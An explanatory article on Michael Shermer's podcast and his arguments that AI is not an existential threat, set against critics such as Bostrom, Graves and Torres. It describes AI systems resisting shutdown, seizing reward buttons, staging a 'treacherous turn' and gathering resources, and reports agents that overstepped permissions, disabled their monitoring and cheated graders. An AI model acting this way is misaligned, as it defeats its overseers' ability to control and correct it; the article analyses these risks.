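# The Michael Shermer Show and Michael Shermer's Skepticism about AI Risk

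## What is The Michael Shermer Show, and how did its host come to write about AI risk?

*The Michael Shermer Show* is an American podcast of long interviews hosted by Michael Shermer, a science writer and the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine. It began in November 2015 as a live event called Science Salon and reached episode 644 in late November 2026. Guests usually come to discuss a new book, and many of the books are unrelated to computers. Shermer has argued in print since 2017 that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to end humanity, and he has questioned guests on both sides of the issue on the show.

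Shermer, born in 1954, studied experimental psychology, raced bicycles professionally over very long distances, and earned a doctorate in the history of science in 1991. That same year he and the artist Pat Linse founded the Skeptics Society, a nonprofit that promotes the scientific testing of strange claims. Its quarterly magazine, *Skeptic*, began in 1992, covering subjects such as creationism, UFOs and Holocaust denial. He also wrote a monthly column in *Scientific American* from April 2001 to January 2019. His best-known books, among them *Why People Believe Weird Things* (1997) and *The Believing Brain* (2011), are about how people, including clever ones, come to believe false things.

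Some of that history carries over to AI. Shermer distinguishes two types of error, believing a falsehood and rejecting a truth, and he has spent most of his career catching the first. When the claim is that everyone alive is under threat, the second could do far more harm. He was also an evangelical Christian as a young man and spent seven years preaching door to door. He mentions this in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (2024), where he writes that the immortality and limitless plenty the greatest enthusiasts expect from AI sound to him "a bit too much like religion". He is about as wary of the people who expect an apocalypse.

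### From salon to podcast

The show grew out of a lecture series that began at the California Institute of Technology in 1992, as Shermer recounted in Skeptic's *100th Episode Special*. In late 2015 the Skeptics Society decided to try something smaller, modeled on the Enlightenment salons where educated people met in private houses to argue about ideas. Skeptic's *Announcing Our New Lecture Series* described monthly afternoon events at the house of a neighbor of Shermer's in Altadena, California. Shermer would talk with a scientist or scholar for 45 minutes, the audience would join the conversation for another 45, and a book signing with wine and snacks would follow. A $50 ticket included the book, and everyone else could watch a free live stream.

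The physicist Lisa Randall was the first guest, on 22 November 2015. She talked about her idea that a disk of dark matter knocked loose the comet that killed the dinosaurs. The recording, Skeptic's *Michael Shermer with Dr. Lisa Randall*, is still in the show's archive as Science Salon number 1.

Science Salon began in 2015, but it existed only as an event and a video for more than two years before becoming a podcast. Skeptic's *Announcing the Science Salon Podcast* is undated, but Skeptic's newsletter archive lists it directly after the issue of 7 March 2018. By then Shermer was already recording some of the conversations remotely, without a live audience.

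The podcast took its present name with episode 150, a 5 January 2021 interview with the Harvard biologist Daniel Lieberman about exercise (Skeptic, 2021). Skeptic's *The Science Salon Podcast Has a New Name!* gives two reasons for the change. People had trouble pronouncing "salon", and most of them missed the allusion to the Enlightenment. Shermer also wanted to cover history, philosophy, politics, economics and questions of race and gender, which most people don't count as science. The format remained a long conversation about a new book, theory or controversy.

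Shermer released about 150 episodes in the five years under the old name and nearly 500 in the six years since, though by the second half of 2026 the pace had settled to roughly one a week. The topics are as varied as the renaming suggested they would be. Within seven weeks that autumn, the guests on *The Michael Shermer Show* included the writer Shelby Steele and his son Eli on racism and white guilt, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio on why consciousness needs a body. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard discussed luck in *How Much Credit Do You Deserve for Your Life?* (2026), and an executive of the infidelity website Ashley Madison explained why people cheat. The psychologist Steven Pinker followed on 27 November in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

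### The case that Shermer argues against

The idea that AI might destroy humanity is old, but it gained famous backers in 2014. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Bill Gates said he was worried too. Shermer opens his 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, with these three men, then turns to the people who had developed the argument.

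Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can do. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Matthew Graves gives a simple reason to expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the calories a body can spare, but a digital brain has neither limit, so it could be much larger and faster. An AI that is good at AI research could also help build a better AI, which could then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement.

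When Graves wrote, no one knew how soon all this might happen. He cites a 2013 survey of leading AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 50% chance that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2050, and a 50% chance that it would greatly surpass people at most jobs within 30 years of that.

Shermer's favorite illustration of what superintelligence might mean comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky pointed out that physics would allow a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. Since a year has about 31.5 million seconds, such a mind would get through a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and a thousand years in under nine hours. Yudkowsky concludes that people who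 wait for trouble to start before acting will already have lost. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only what is physically possible, not what any particular machine will do. It also covers only speed of thought, and such a mind would still have to wait for a chemical to react or a package to arrive.

An AI's speed would be no threat if its goals matched people's. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. This takes more than writing clear instructions, because modern systems learn from examples and rewards, and Graves describes how both can go wrong. Suppose a system learns to label photographs of cats, and someone then shows it a cartoon cat. The photographs can't settle whether the cartoon counts as a cat, because they fit both a definition that includes cartoons and one that doesn't. Human values leave far more cases open. Or suppose a trainer presses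 a button to reward a system for good behavior. The system learns to bring about the reward. While it is weak, the best way to do that is to please the trainer, but a much more capable system might do better by taking over the button.

Bostrom's thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer, shows how a mistake of this kind could lead to catastrophe. Somebody builds a very capable AI and gives it one goal, to make paperclips. The goal doesn't specify how many are enough, so when the AI runs out of raw material, it turns to whatever other atoms it can reach, including those in human bodies, and goes on to convert the Earth and then more and more of space. It does this without hating anyone. Almost any goal without a stopping point would lead to the same result. The damage comes from the AI's instrumental goals, such as gathering resources, which it pursues because they help it reach another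 goal.

Staying switched on is another instrumental goal. When Shermer retells the story in *Skeptic*, he remarks that the machine apparently has no off switch, as if Bostrom had forgotten to include one. Shermer himself reports the worriers' answer in *Skeptic* in 2024, citing the filmmaker James Barrat, who says that an AI can't finish its task if it is turned off, so an AI clever enough to see this has a reason to prevent it. The missing switch is therefore part of what the argument is meant to establish, not an oversight, though one can dispute that step.

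An outcome like this is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A world in which people survive with no say over anything would also qualify. People who take the risk seriously differ enormously over how large it is. Graves asks readers to assess the hazards calmly and to work on those that seem likely enough. An AI doom argument is an argument that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Yudkowsky made one in a March 2023 *Time* article, where he called the death of everyone on Earth the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions.

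Shermer's 2017 column quotes with approval the British engineer Alan Winfield, who calls the risk improbable but "not impossible". That view contradicts Yudkowsky's, but Graves could accept it and carry on as before, because even a small chance of losing everything may be worth a lot of effort to reduce.

### What Shermer has written about AI

Shermer came to the subject through hopeful predictions about technology. He once spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology, though the talk's title, as given in Singularity Weblog's *Michael Shermer*, suggests it was more about civilization than machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as the point at which technical change becomes so fast that a single year brings more of it than all earlier history. Shermer doubted that it was close. In his *Scientific American* column *In the Year 9595*, Shermer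 (2012) starts with Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, and asks whether Watson knew that it had won.

The danger of AI, as opposed to its promise, came up when the website Edge put its annual question to scientists and other intellectuals in January 2015. According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, nearly 200 people answered, and the prompt itself mentioned both superintelligence and existential risks. Shermer was among them, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Pinker. His main texts on AI since then are these:

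- January 2015: an answer to Edge's question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), which recommends expecting small steps upward from AI instead of a great leap or a collapse.
- March 2017: a one-page column in *Scientific American*, "Apocalypse AI" in print and "Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet" online, with four reasons to doubt the doom scenarios. It was online by 15 February, when Edge ran an excerpt.
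- 2017: a longer article in *Skeptic*, volume 22, number 2, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, which places the fear of AI in a long line of alarms about overpopulation, nanotechnology and much else.
- 26 July 2024: the online publication of "When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia", also in *Skeptic*, which extends the case to seven reasons. Protopia is the technology writer Kevin Kelly's word for a future that gets slightly better each year.

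These four are largely one argument that Shermer has kept revising. The 2024 essay repeats whole sentences from the *Skeptic* article of 2017, and it reuses remarks by Winfield, Pinker and the science writer Michael Chorost that Shermer had quoted in the column of that year. It adds an argument from Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), but it differs mainly in what Shermer was responding to. By 2024 this included ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, and an open letter of March 2023, eventually with more than 33,000 signatures, that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Most of the reasoning is therefore older than the AI systems that people now argue about. Shermer's points about what machines could want are no weaker for being seven years old, but his points about how slowly AI is progressing may be out of date.

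Shermer doesn't call AI harmless either. In his 2024 Skeptic essay, he recommends a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that sorts the serious dangers into four categories: malicious use, a race between companies or countries, accidents inside organizations, and rogue AIs. The recommendation is slightly odd because the rest of his essay argues against possibilities that the paper discusses in the rogue AI category. These include AI systems that seek power because it is useful for their goals, and that deceive people to appear under control.

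In 2017, *Skeptic* printed the opposite case alongside Shermer's own. The contents page of the issue, Skeptic's *Artificial Superintelligence*, lists Graves's article first, then Shermer's under a more open title, "Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?" A third article, by Peter Kassan, doubts AI on other grounds, after what it calls 50 years "of mostly empty promises and disappointments". Graves had evidently read Shermer's article before the issue went to press, because he replies by name to one of its objections, that the path to disaster depends on too many separate claims all being true. That November, the magazine republished Graves's article for its newsletter readers. Two weeks earlier, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had published a less friendly reply to Shermer. Its main complaint was that he raises the problem of misaligned goals but never deals with it.

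## Would a powerful AI want anything that could harm people?

Most of Shermer's case concerns motive. He thinks people who fear AI have given it a human personality, usually an unpleasant one. His critics mostly agree that it's a mistake to imagine AI this way, but they deny that the danger depends on AI having a human personality.

### Emotions and alpha males

Shermer argues that emotions evolved as shortcuts because an animal's brain can't work out the odds of every danger in time. Anger makes the animal fight back, fear makes it retreat, and disgust makes it spit out what might poison it. In his 2024 Skeptic essay, he reasons that an AI doesn't need such shortcuts, so nobody would build them in except perhaps terrorists, which he considers a problem with human nature rather than with computers.

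Shermer (2017) had already called the comparison between natural and artificial intelligence a false analogy in his *Scientific American* column *Apocalypse A.I.*, and quoted Pinker to explain why. Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. The quotation is from Pinker (2015), *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, which traces despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on one species of primate. Pinker made the point again in his 2018 book, excerpted in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, where he observes that jets fly better than eagles but no one expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle.

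Émile Torres, a scholar of existential risk, wrote the hostile reply in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). According to Torres, few warnings are more common in the AI safety literature than the one against projecting human traits onto machines. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), for example, begins with a section on this mistake and borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, and the artists apparently never considered why a giant insect would be attracted to her. Bostrom goes further than Shermer, arguing that an AI could be even less like us than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only goal might be to count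 the grains of sand on a beach.

Shermer is right that machines needn't share human drives, but he wrongly supposes that his opponents disagree. Torres is a little unfair to accuse Shermer of believing that a dangerous AI would have to be evil. Early in the article Torres was answering (in the version on Pocketmags), Shermer describes the feared AI as amoral and indifferent to people, although he then argues against emotionally evil computers.

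The absence of human emotions is also less comforting than Shermer suggests. Graves, a staff writer at MIRI when he wrote for Skeptic, agrees that AI systems will probably lack aggression and a lust for power, but he expects them to lack empathy, fairness and respect for the same reason. Shermer's assumption that someone would have to program emotions in has also become weaker since 2017. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can reproduce spite or ambition in text without anyone having chosen to add it, whether or not they feel anything.

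### A premise that both sides share

Both the column and the 2024 essay leave out the middle of Pinker's passage, which contains the argument. Pinker writes there that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". So nobody can tell what a system is trying to do from how clever it is.

Bostrom had made nearly the same claim three years earlier and called it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, which is close to Pinker's definition.

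Pinker uses the idea against people who assume that a very intelligent machine would want to rule, and Bostrom uses it against people who assume that it would be wise or kind. Both uses are legitimate. If goals don't come with intelligence, they have to come from the machine's design and training, and neither a desire to rule nor benevolence is the natural result. Pinker's example of a harmless AI is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that cheerfully barbecues itself for people to eat. Bostrom would accept that a superintelligent shmoo is possible, but he would ask who knows how to build one, since his thesis is about which minds could exist, not how easy they are to build.

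### How a harmless goal could do harm

Bostrom's second claim, which Pinker's argument doesn't address, is that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with nothing else in common would all have reason to pursue them. These goals include survival, gathering resources, getting smarter and keeping one's final goals unchanged. He dislikes calling them "drives" and compares them to filing taxes. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. People fill them out because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want. Most people file taxes without having inherited an urge to do so, whereas Pinker treats the urge to dominate as something that a species either inherited or didn't.

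Graves explains how this could go wrong with a goal as modest as putting one strawberry on a plate and then stopping. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a strawberry on the plate has a value of 1 and any other outcome has a value of 0, a plan that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

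If the machine has put the strawberry on the plate and is 99.9% sure it has, its score is 0.999. A second camera might raise that to 0.9999. Seizing the world's computers to simulate every way it might be mistaken could raise the score a little more. Since the goal doesn't reward leaving things alone, that plan ranks above more sensible ones. Bostrom describes the same problem with an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and can keep recounting them forever. His argument assumes that the agent doesn't have to give up anything it cares about to use the extra resources.

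A powerful AI could come into conflict with people because resources are limited. Energy, computers and raw materials help with nearly any project, and humans are already using them. Graves says conflict follows unless agents care about one another's welfare or are so evenly matched that trade benefits them more than force. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal might meet neither condition. Torres compares humanity's position to that of an ant colony on land where people want to build a suburb. The builders don't hate the ants, but they are far more powerful and want the land.

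Graves considered two of the obvious repairs. Engineers could penalize the machine for large side effects, but it is hard to define a side effect in a way that a clever machine can't exploit. Or they could have it stop once a plan is good enough, but the easiest way to reach "good enough" might still be to build a second machine without the restriction. Graves presented these as open research problems and thought that researchers had made some progress on them.

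This argument answers Pinker's alpha-male objection because no step requires aggression, but it leaves uncertain how likely such a machine is. The strawberry machine pursues only a single number, and neither Graves nor Bostrom shows that training a neural network would produce anything so single-minded. Today's AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks by themselves, ordinarily finish a job and stop. Shermer could accept the argument's logic and still ask why anyone should expect such a machine to exist.

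### What does it mean for a machine to want something?

Shermer has a more radical objection, taken from the science writer Michael Chorost, that would rule out the strawberry scenario from the start. In Slate's *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (2016), Chorost argues that an AI without feelings can't want anything, and so can't act independently. To threaten humanity, it would have to want, say, to cover the Earth in solar panels, then think of ways around human resistance and want to carry those out too. Chorost points to AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten the world's Go champion. It took no pleasure in winning, didn't know it was playing, and could never have asked to play chess instead.

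Torres calls this perhaps the worst error in Shermer's article, and replies that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything. This is a weak reply because a runaway bulldozer can't respond to resistance, which is what Chorost was talking about, and people can get out of its way. Torres has a better example from Olle Häggström, another scholar of existential risk. A heat-seeking missile has no emotions either, but it changes course when its target does.

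The disagreement is largely about the word "want". If wanting means having a certain feeling, Chorost may well be right that no existing machine wants anything. But the AI doom argument requires only a system that chooses actions because they lead to some result, and tries others when those fail. Chorost's example, AlphaGo, counts against him because it already did this within the limits of a Go board, answering its opponent's resistance throughout the game without any feelings.

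Pinker and Chorost disagree about what wanting is, so Shermer can't side with both, though he quotes Pinker as if they agreed. In his 2015 essay, Pinker calls motivation "a kind of feedback and control". A machine can have that whether or not it feels anything, and a thermostat has a little of it.

Unlike a Go program, AI agents can act outside a game. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes some agents that overstepped their permissions to complete a task, after questioning in their written reasoning whether this was ethical or allowed. By mid-October, OpenAI had published a total of 19 cases of misbehavior. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in two cases agents weakened OpenAI's own monitoring. The company suggests that the cause may have been "benign" over-persistence, but admits that it has no "satisfying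 explanation".

If the benign reading is right, these agents were trying too hard to finish their assigned work, not seeking power. Pinker could fairly point out that none of them behaved like an alpha male, but Graves never predicted that they would. He predicted that a capable system would treat restrictions as obstacles when they blocked its goal, and some of these agents did. The critics were right that a machine doesn't need feelings to act against its makers' wishes. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the larger claim that a superintelligence would gather resources without limit, since these agents had ordinary, finite jobs.

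### Brilliant and foolish at once

The 2024 essay also includes an argument from Pinker's 2018 book that the disaster scenarios are self-refuting. They assume that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. A fuller version of the argument in Popular Science discusses two such scenarios. In one, an AI in charge of a dam floods a town to keep the water at the right level. In the other, an AI told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. Pinker compares these machines to the robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "Kill the light" and shoots the lamp. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and finding the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals.

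Events have favored Pinker on the first of these. Language models are good at interpreting loosely worded requests. ChatGPT, for example, interprets a request to kill a light as a request to switch it off. Some of the critics' examples are therefore less convincing now. Torres imagines a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and delivers a passenger covered in vomit. Torres says the remedy is to add more values, such as not running anyone over and not cutting across farm fields. A system that has learned from human writing already has the information in that list.

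A system that understands what people want won't necessarily act on it. A salesperson on commission may understand that the company wants satisfied customers and still sell them warranties they don't need, because the commission depends on sales. Similarly, in Graves's example of the reward button, a capable system takes over the button instead of pleasing its trainer. It understands what the trainer wants but has learned to pursue something else.

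Pinker's remark about conflicting goals is in tension with his earlier remark that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If they are, intelligence can only balance the goals a system already has. An AI that cares about both the water level and the town will find a sensible compromise, but one that cares only about the water level has no reason to give any weight to what the townspeople would say, even if it can predict it exactly. Pinker's objection therefore works against the literal-minded genie but has little force against a system that training has given the wrong goal.

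The foolish humans are also more plausible than he suggests, because people could hand over control gradually. In Skeptic, Graves describes a commercial pressure to remove people from one decision after another, because keeping a human involved costs more as a system gets better at deciding. The makers can test the system at every stage and still miss the unusual case in which its goal differs from theirs.

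Some critics make the problem sound harder than they have shown it to be. Torres suggests that getting an AI's values 90% right may be no better than getting nine digits of a ten-digit phone number right, which won't reach someone who is 90% like the person you wanted. But unlike a mostly correct phone number, mostly correct values might still give us part of what we want, especially if they include not killing people.

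### Could an AI learn right from wrong?

Chorost, and Shermer after him, have a fallback argument in case an AI did acquire feelings. From then on, they argue, it would face rewards and punishments, many of them from people, and would have to develop a moral sense to survive. By the time it could think of covering the planet in solar panels, it would know that doing so was wrong.

Shermer supports this with the philosopher Peter Singer's image of an "escalator of reason". Chorost explains it with a quarrel in a small tribe. One member says he should get more nuts than another, who asks why. "Because" won't satisfy anybody, so he has to give a reason, and then others can ask whether that reason justifies a larger share. People who argue this way find it hard to consider only their own interests or their family's. Pinker sees the same process behind the long decline of violence. According to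 Slate, Singer was writing about people and other animals; Chorost extended the idea to AI.

Chorost thinks that machines would come to have feelings only by evolving, over many generations, in an environment harsh enough to destroy the ones that failed. This fits badly with the rest of Shermer's case, because he opened by arguing that anger and the other dangerous emotions come from evolution. Robots that had evolved a conscience this way would probably have evolved anger too.

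Chorost's reasons for expecting good behavior also depend on the AI being weak. He writes that AIs will be moral because they will need to bargain in an economy that humans dominate, and because humans will resist AIs that behave badly. Neither reason applies once an AI no longer needs to bargain and can overcome resistance. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with people while cooperation produces more digits, but it will destroy them as soon as it expects that to produce more.

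Even if reasoning does lead any sufficiently intelligent mind to moral truths, an AI might not act on them. Bostrom argues that this holds even if no one could fully understand those truths without being moved to act on them, because an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability that understanding requires. Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something also implies that reasoning well doesn't guarantee wanting to be good. Shermer relies on that distinction when he doubts that an AI would want to conquer anyone, but ignores it when he hopes that one would reason its way to kindness. The OpenAI agents that raised an ethical doubt and went ahead anyway are a small example of ethical reasoning failing to change behavior, though what a model writes in its reasoning is an uncertain guide to what drives its behavior.

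A more promising version of the idea is for people to teach the AI deliberately. Bostrom allows that this might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, and Graves expects that some kind of childhood or apprenticeship will be necessary. But Graves points out that human children belong to a species that evolved to cooperate in groups, so experience with them may lead people to underestimate how hard it is to bring up a machine.

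An AI can also learn bad behavior from the rewards it gets in training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, sees reason to believe that training rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating. If a scoring program fails to detect a cheat, he explains, it rewards the agent anyway, and the same cheat becomes more likely next time. Chorost counted on people to punish an AI for behaving badly, but they can do so only when they detect the behavior. In a September 2026 statement that appears in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI doubted that the industry's alignment and monitoring methods were good enough for it to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

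## Does disaster need too many steps, and would there be time to stop it?

Shermer also argues that a great many things would have to go wrong before AI killed everyone, and that people would have time to step in. This argument doesn't depend on the machine's goals.

### Winfield's five ifs

The argument comes from Winfield. Shermer quotes the same passage in 2017 and again in his 2024 essay in Skeptic. It makes disaster depend on five conditions:

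1. People build an AI that equals a human.
2. The AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It succeeds in making itself superintelligent.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Only then, Winfield says, "we may well have a problem". The chance of all five is the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened, multiplied together. Neither man offers numbers, so the ones here are invented. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't show whether disaster is improbable. Even at 40% each, the total is about 1%, which is improbable but would be an alarming chance of extinction.

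The phrase "given that" matters most for the last step, which concerns a machine already far cleverer than the people trying to stop it. Today's chatbots are easy to switch off, so anyone who judges that step by them will put the total probability too low.

The second "if" in the chain may be unnecessary. Engineers can't say exactly what goes on inside the neural networks they train, as the geologist Marc Defant notes in Skeptic's *Is AI a Threat?* (2024), yet they keep improving them. An AI could presumably also improve its successors without full understanding. Dropping one 50% step doubles the overall probability to about 6%.

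Winfield also thinks the fear of superintelligence gets more attention than it deserves. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) asks readers to imagine that somebody invents faster-than-light travel within a century. He then imagines describing one nightmare after another about its misuse, until they forget climate change and want the research stopped. This illustrates well how a vivid story can distract people from asking whether its premise is likely. But the comparison is unfair, because faster-than-light travel conflicts with known physics, whereas several large companies are openly trying to build human-level AI.

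### More than one way to get there

Graves accepts that the probabilities multiply. In Skeptic, he explains this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a woman named Linda. She can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet extra detail often makes a story feel more believable. Graves's own example is a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia, which sounds more likely if the story includes a Russian plane shot down over Syria.

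That should make readers wary of some writing on Graves's side of the debate. Shermer's 2024 essay quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI covering the Earth with solar panels, cooling towers and rocket launchers. Each detail makes the scene easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described.

Graves replies that his argument doesn't depend on any particular route to AGI. AGI might come from better algorithms, faster hardware, or brain scans detailed enough for engineers to copy what the brain does. If one route fails, another may still succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%.

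This calculation assumes that the two routes are independent. If both would fail for the same reason, the second adds little, and if they always succeed or fail together, the total stays at 20%. Graves's three routes also lead only to AGI, which is the first of Winfield's ifs. A disaster would still require the machine to have a harmful goal and people to fail to stop it. If each of those has a 50% chance, an independent second route raises the risk of disaster from 5% to 9%. Graves would say that there are also many wrong goals, and that most of them would lead to conflict over resources, but this is the hardest part of his case to establish for real systems.

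One can also reverse Winfield's argument. Suppose ten companies each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 95% chance of making it safe. The chance that all ten are safe is only about 60%, so survival now seems to need too many things to go right. The person describing a scenario chooses how many steps to divide it into, which is a good reason to distrust any conclusion that rests on the number of steps. Asking which step is weakest is more useful. Shermer thinks it is the last, because he expects people to see the danger coming.

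### Is AI progressing slowly enough?

In 2017, Shermer wrote that AI had developed "much slower than predicted, allowing time to build in checks at each stage". He also cited Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who joked that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there.

By 2024, he was relying less on AI being slow than on its being gradual, as in protopia. His example in Skeptic is the car, which has improved since the 1950s through many additions such as seat belts, air bags, anti-lock brakes and rearview cameras. None of them transformed the world, and engineers could fix problems along the way. Kelly, who coined the word "protopia", adds a moral argument. A stone hammer can build a house or kill a person, and before it existed nobody had that choice. Kelly considers the new choice a good in itself,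 which tips the balance very slightly toward progress.

The hammer argument assumes that people will still be around to choose, which an existential risk puts in doubt. Another of Kelly's stories, which Shermer also repeats, counts against the idea that gradual change gives good warning. Kelly once went through old magazines to see what people had expected of the Web. Most had expected better television, a view he had partly shared. Although the Web grew step by step, they missed its most important feature, that users would create most of the content.

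Torres objects that AI, unlike a car, could design a better version of itself. If each round of this recursive self-improvement speeds up the next, progress could become explosive. Whether it does depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then all the improvements together take less than two years, however many there are. But if the problems get harder at the same rate as the AI gets better, every improvement takes a year and progress doesn't speed up. Torres doesn't claim to know how likely explosive progress is.

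AI progress in 2026 has been fast. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When it came out in March, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every environment and that the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Developers do aim at well-known tests, and a high score on this one doesn't make a model an AGI. Still, anyone expecting scores to rise slowly would have had about eight months to react.

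The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is more mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI is automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved. But the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) explains that AI systems now help researchers design, tune and debug their successors and generate training data. The lab released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, though Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying that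 the process runs on its own.

These statements can be reconciled, because large gains in some tasks can produce a modest gain overall. If AI did half of a project ten times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would still take 55% of the original time. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about a run of new products, which may have made him more enthusiastic. Torres's explosion has not happened, but it is also no longer fair to describe AI as "much slower than predicted."

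For Shermer's argument to hold, people must have enough time, notice the problem and be able to fix it. He writes that Bostrom's "treacherous turn" will come with road signs and leave enough time to grab the wheel. But Bostrom uses the phrase for an AI that behaves well while it is weak, because good behavior serves its purposes, and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. Such an AI would have strong reason to hide any warning signs. Shermer could argue that it would make mistakes while it was still weak, or that researchers would catch it scheming, but he would have to support that claim.

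Graves also doubts that engineers could add the checks later. His example in Skeptic is the programming language C, whose designers chose an efficient way to handle text over a secure one. That choice led to many flaws that let data spill into the wrong part of a computer's memory and were hard to repair. Safety might likewise require a different kind of AI from the start. If so, a company that raced ahead and then stopped at the first sign of danger might have to start over while its competitors kept going.

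### Why not just turn it off?

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, answered Musk and Hawking by asking whether people wouldn't notice and then "go about turning these computers off". Shermer quotes this reply in 2017. He also mentions an off switch that Google DeepMind had been working on, nicknamed the "big red button".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, later a guest on Shermer's show, illustrates why a button might not be enough with a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Barrat's point about staying switched on applies to this machine too, because if it were sufficiently intelligent, disabling the off switch would become a step toward fetching the coffee.

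Defant quotes this example in Skeptic and answers it with the work of Emmanuel Maggiori, an AI engineer who wrote *Smart Until It's Dumb* (2023). Maggiori describes machine learning as filling in the blanks of a template. A robot that crosses streets might have a rule such as "if the nearest car is closer than some distance, wait", and training finds the distance that works best. Some systems produce their own data by trying actions and measuring the results, but people still decide which actions are available. Maggiori asks why anyone would include "disable the off-switch" in a coffee machine's list of available actions. Even if someone did, the machine would have to try that action by chance and then measure a real difference in coffee delivery.

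This is a good answer for a machine with a short, fixed list of actions. AlphaZero, the Google program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, could discover brilliant moves but could do nothing outside those games. But if an AI agent can type any command on a computer, nobody has to put "disable the off-switch" on a list, because the commands that would do it are already available. The agent also doesn't have to discover off switches by trial and error, because the text it was trained on describes them. Defant's own article describes GPT-4 using software tools, with very little instruction, to check a user's calendar, email other people and book a dinner, which is already far more flexible than following a template for crossing the street.

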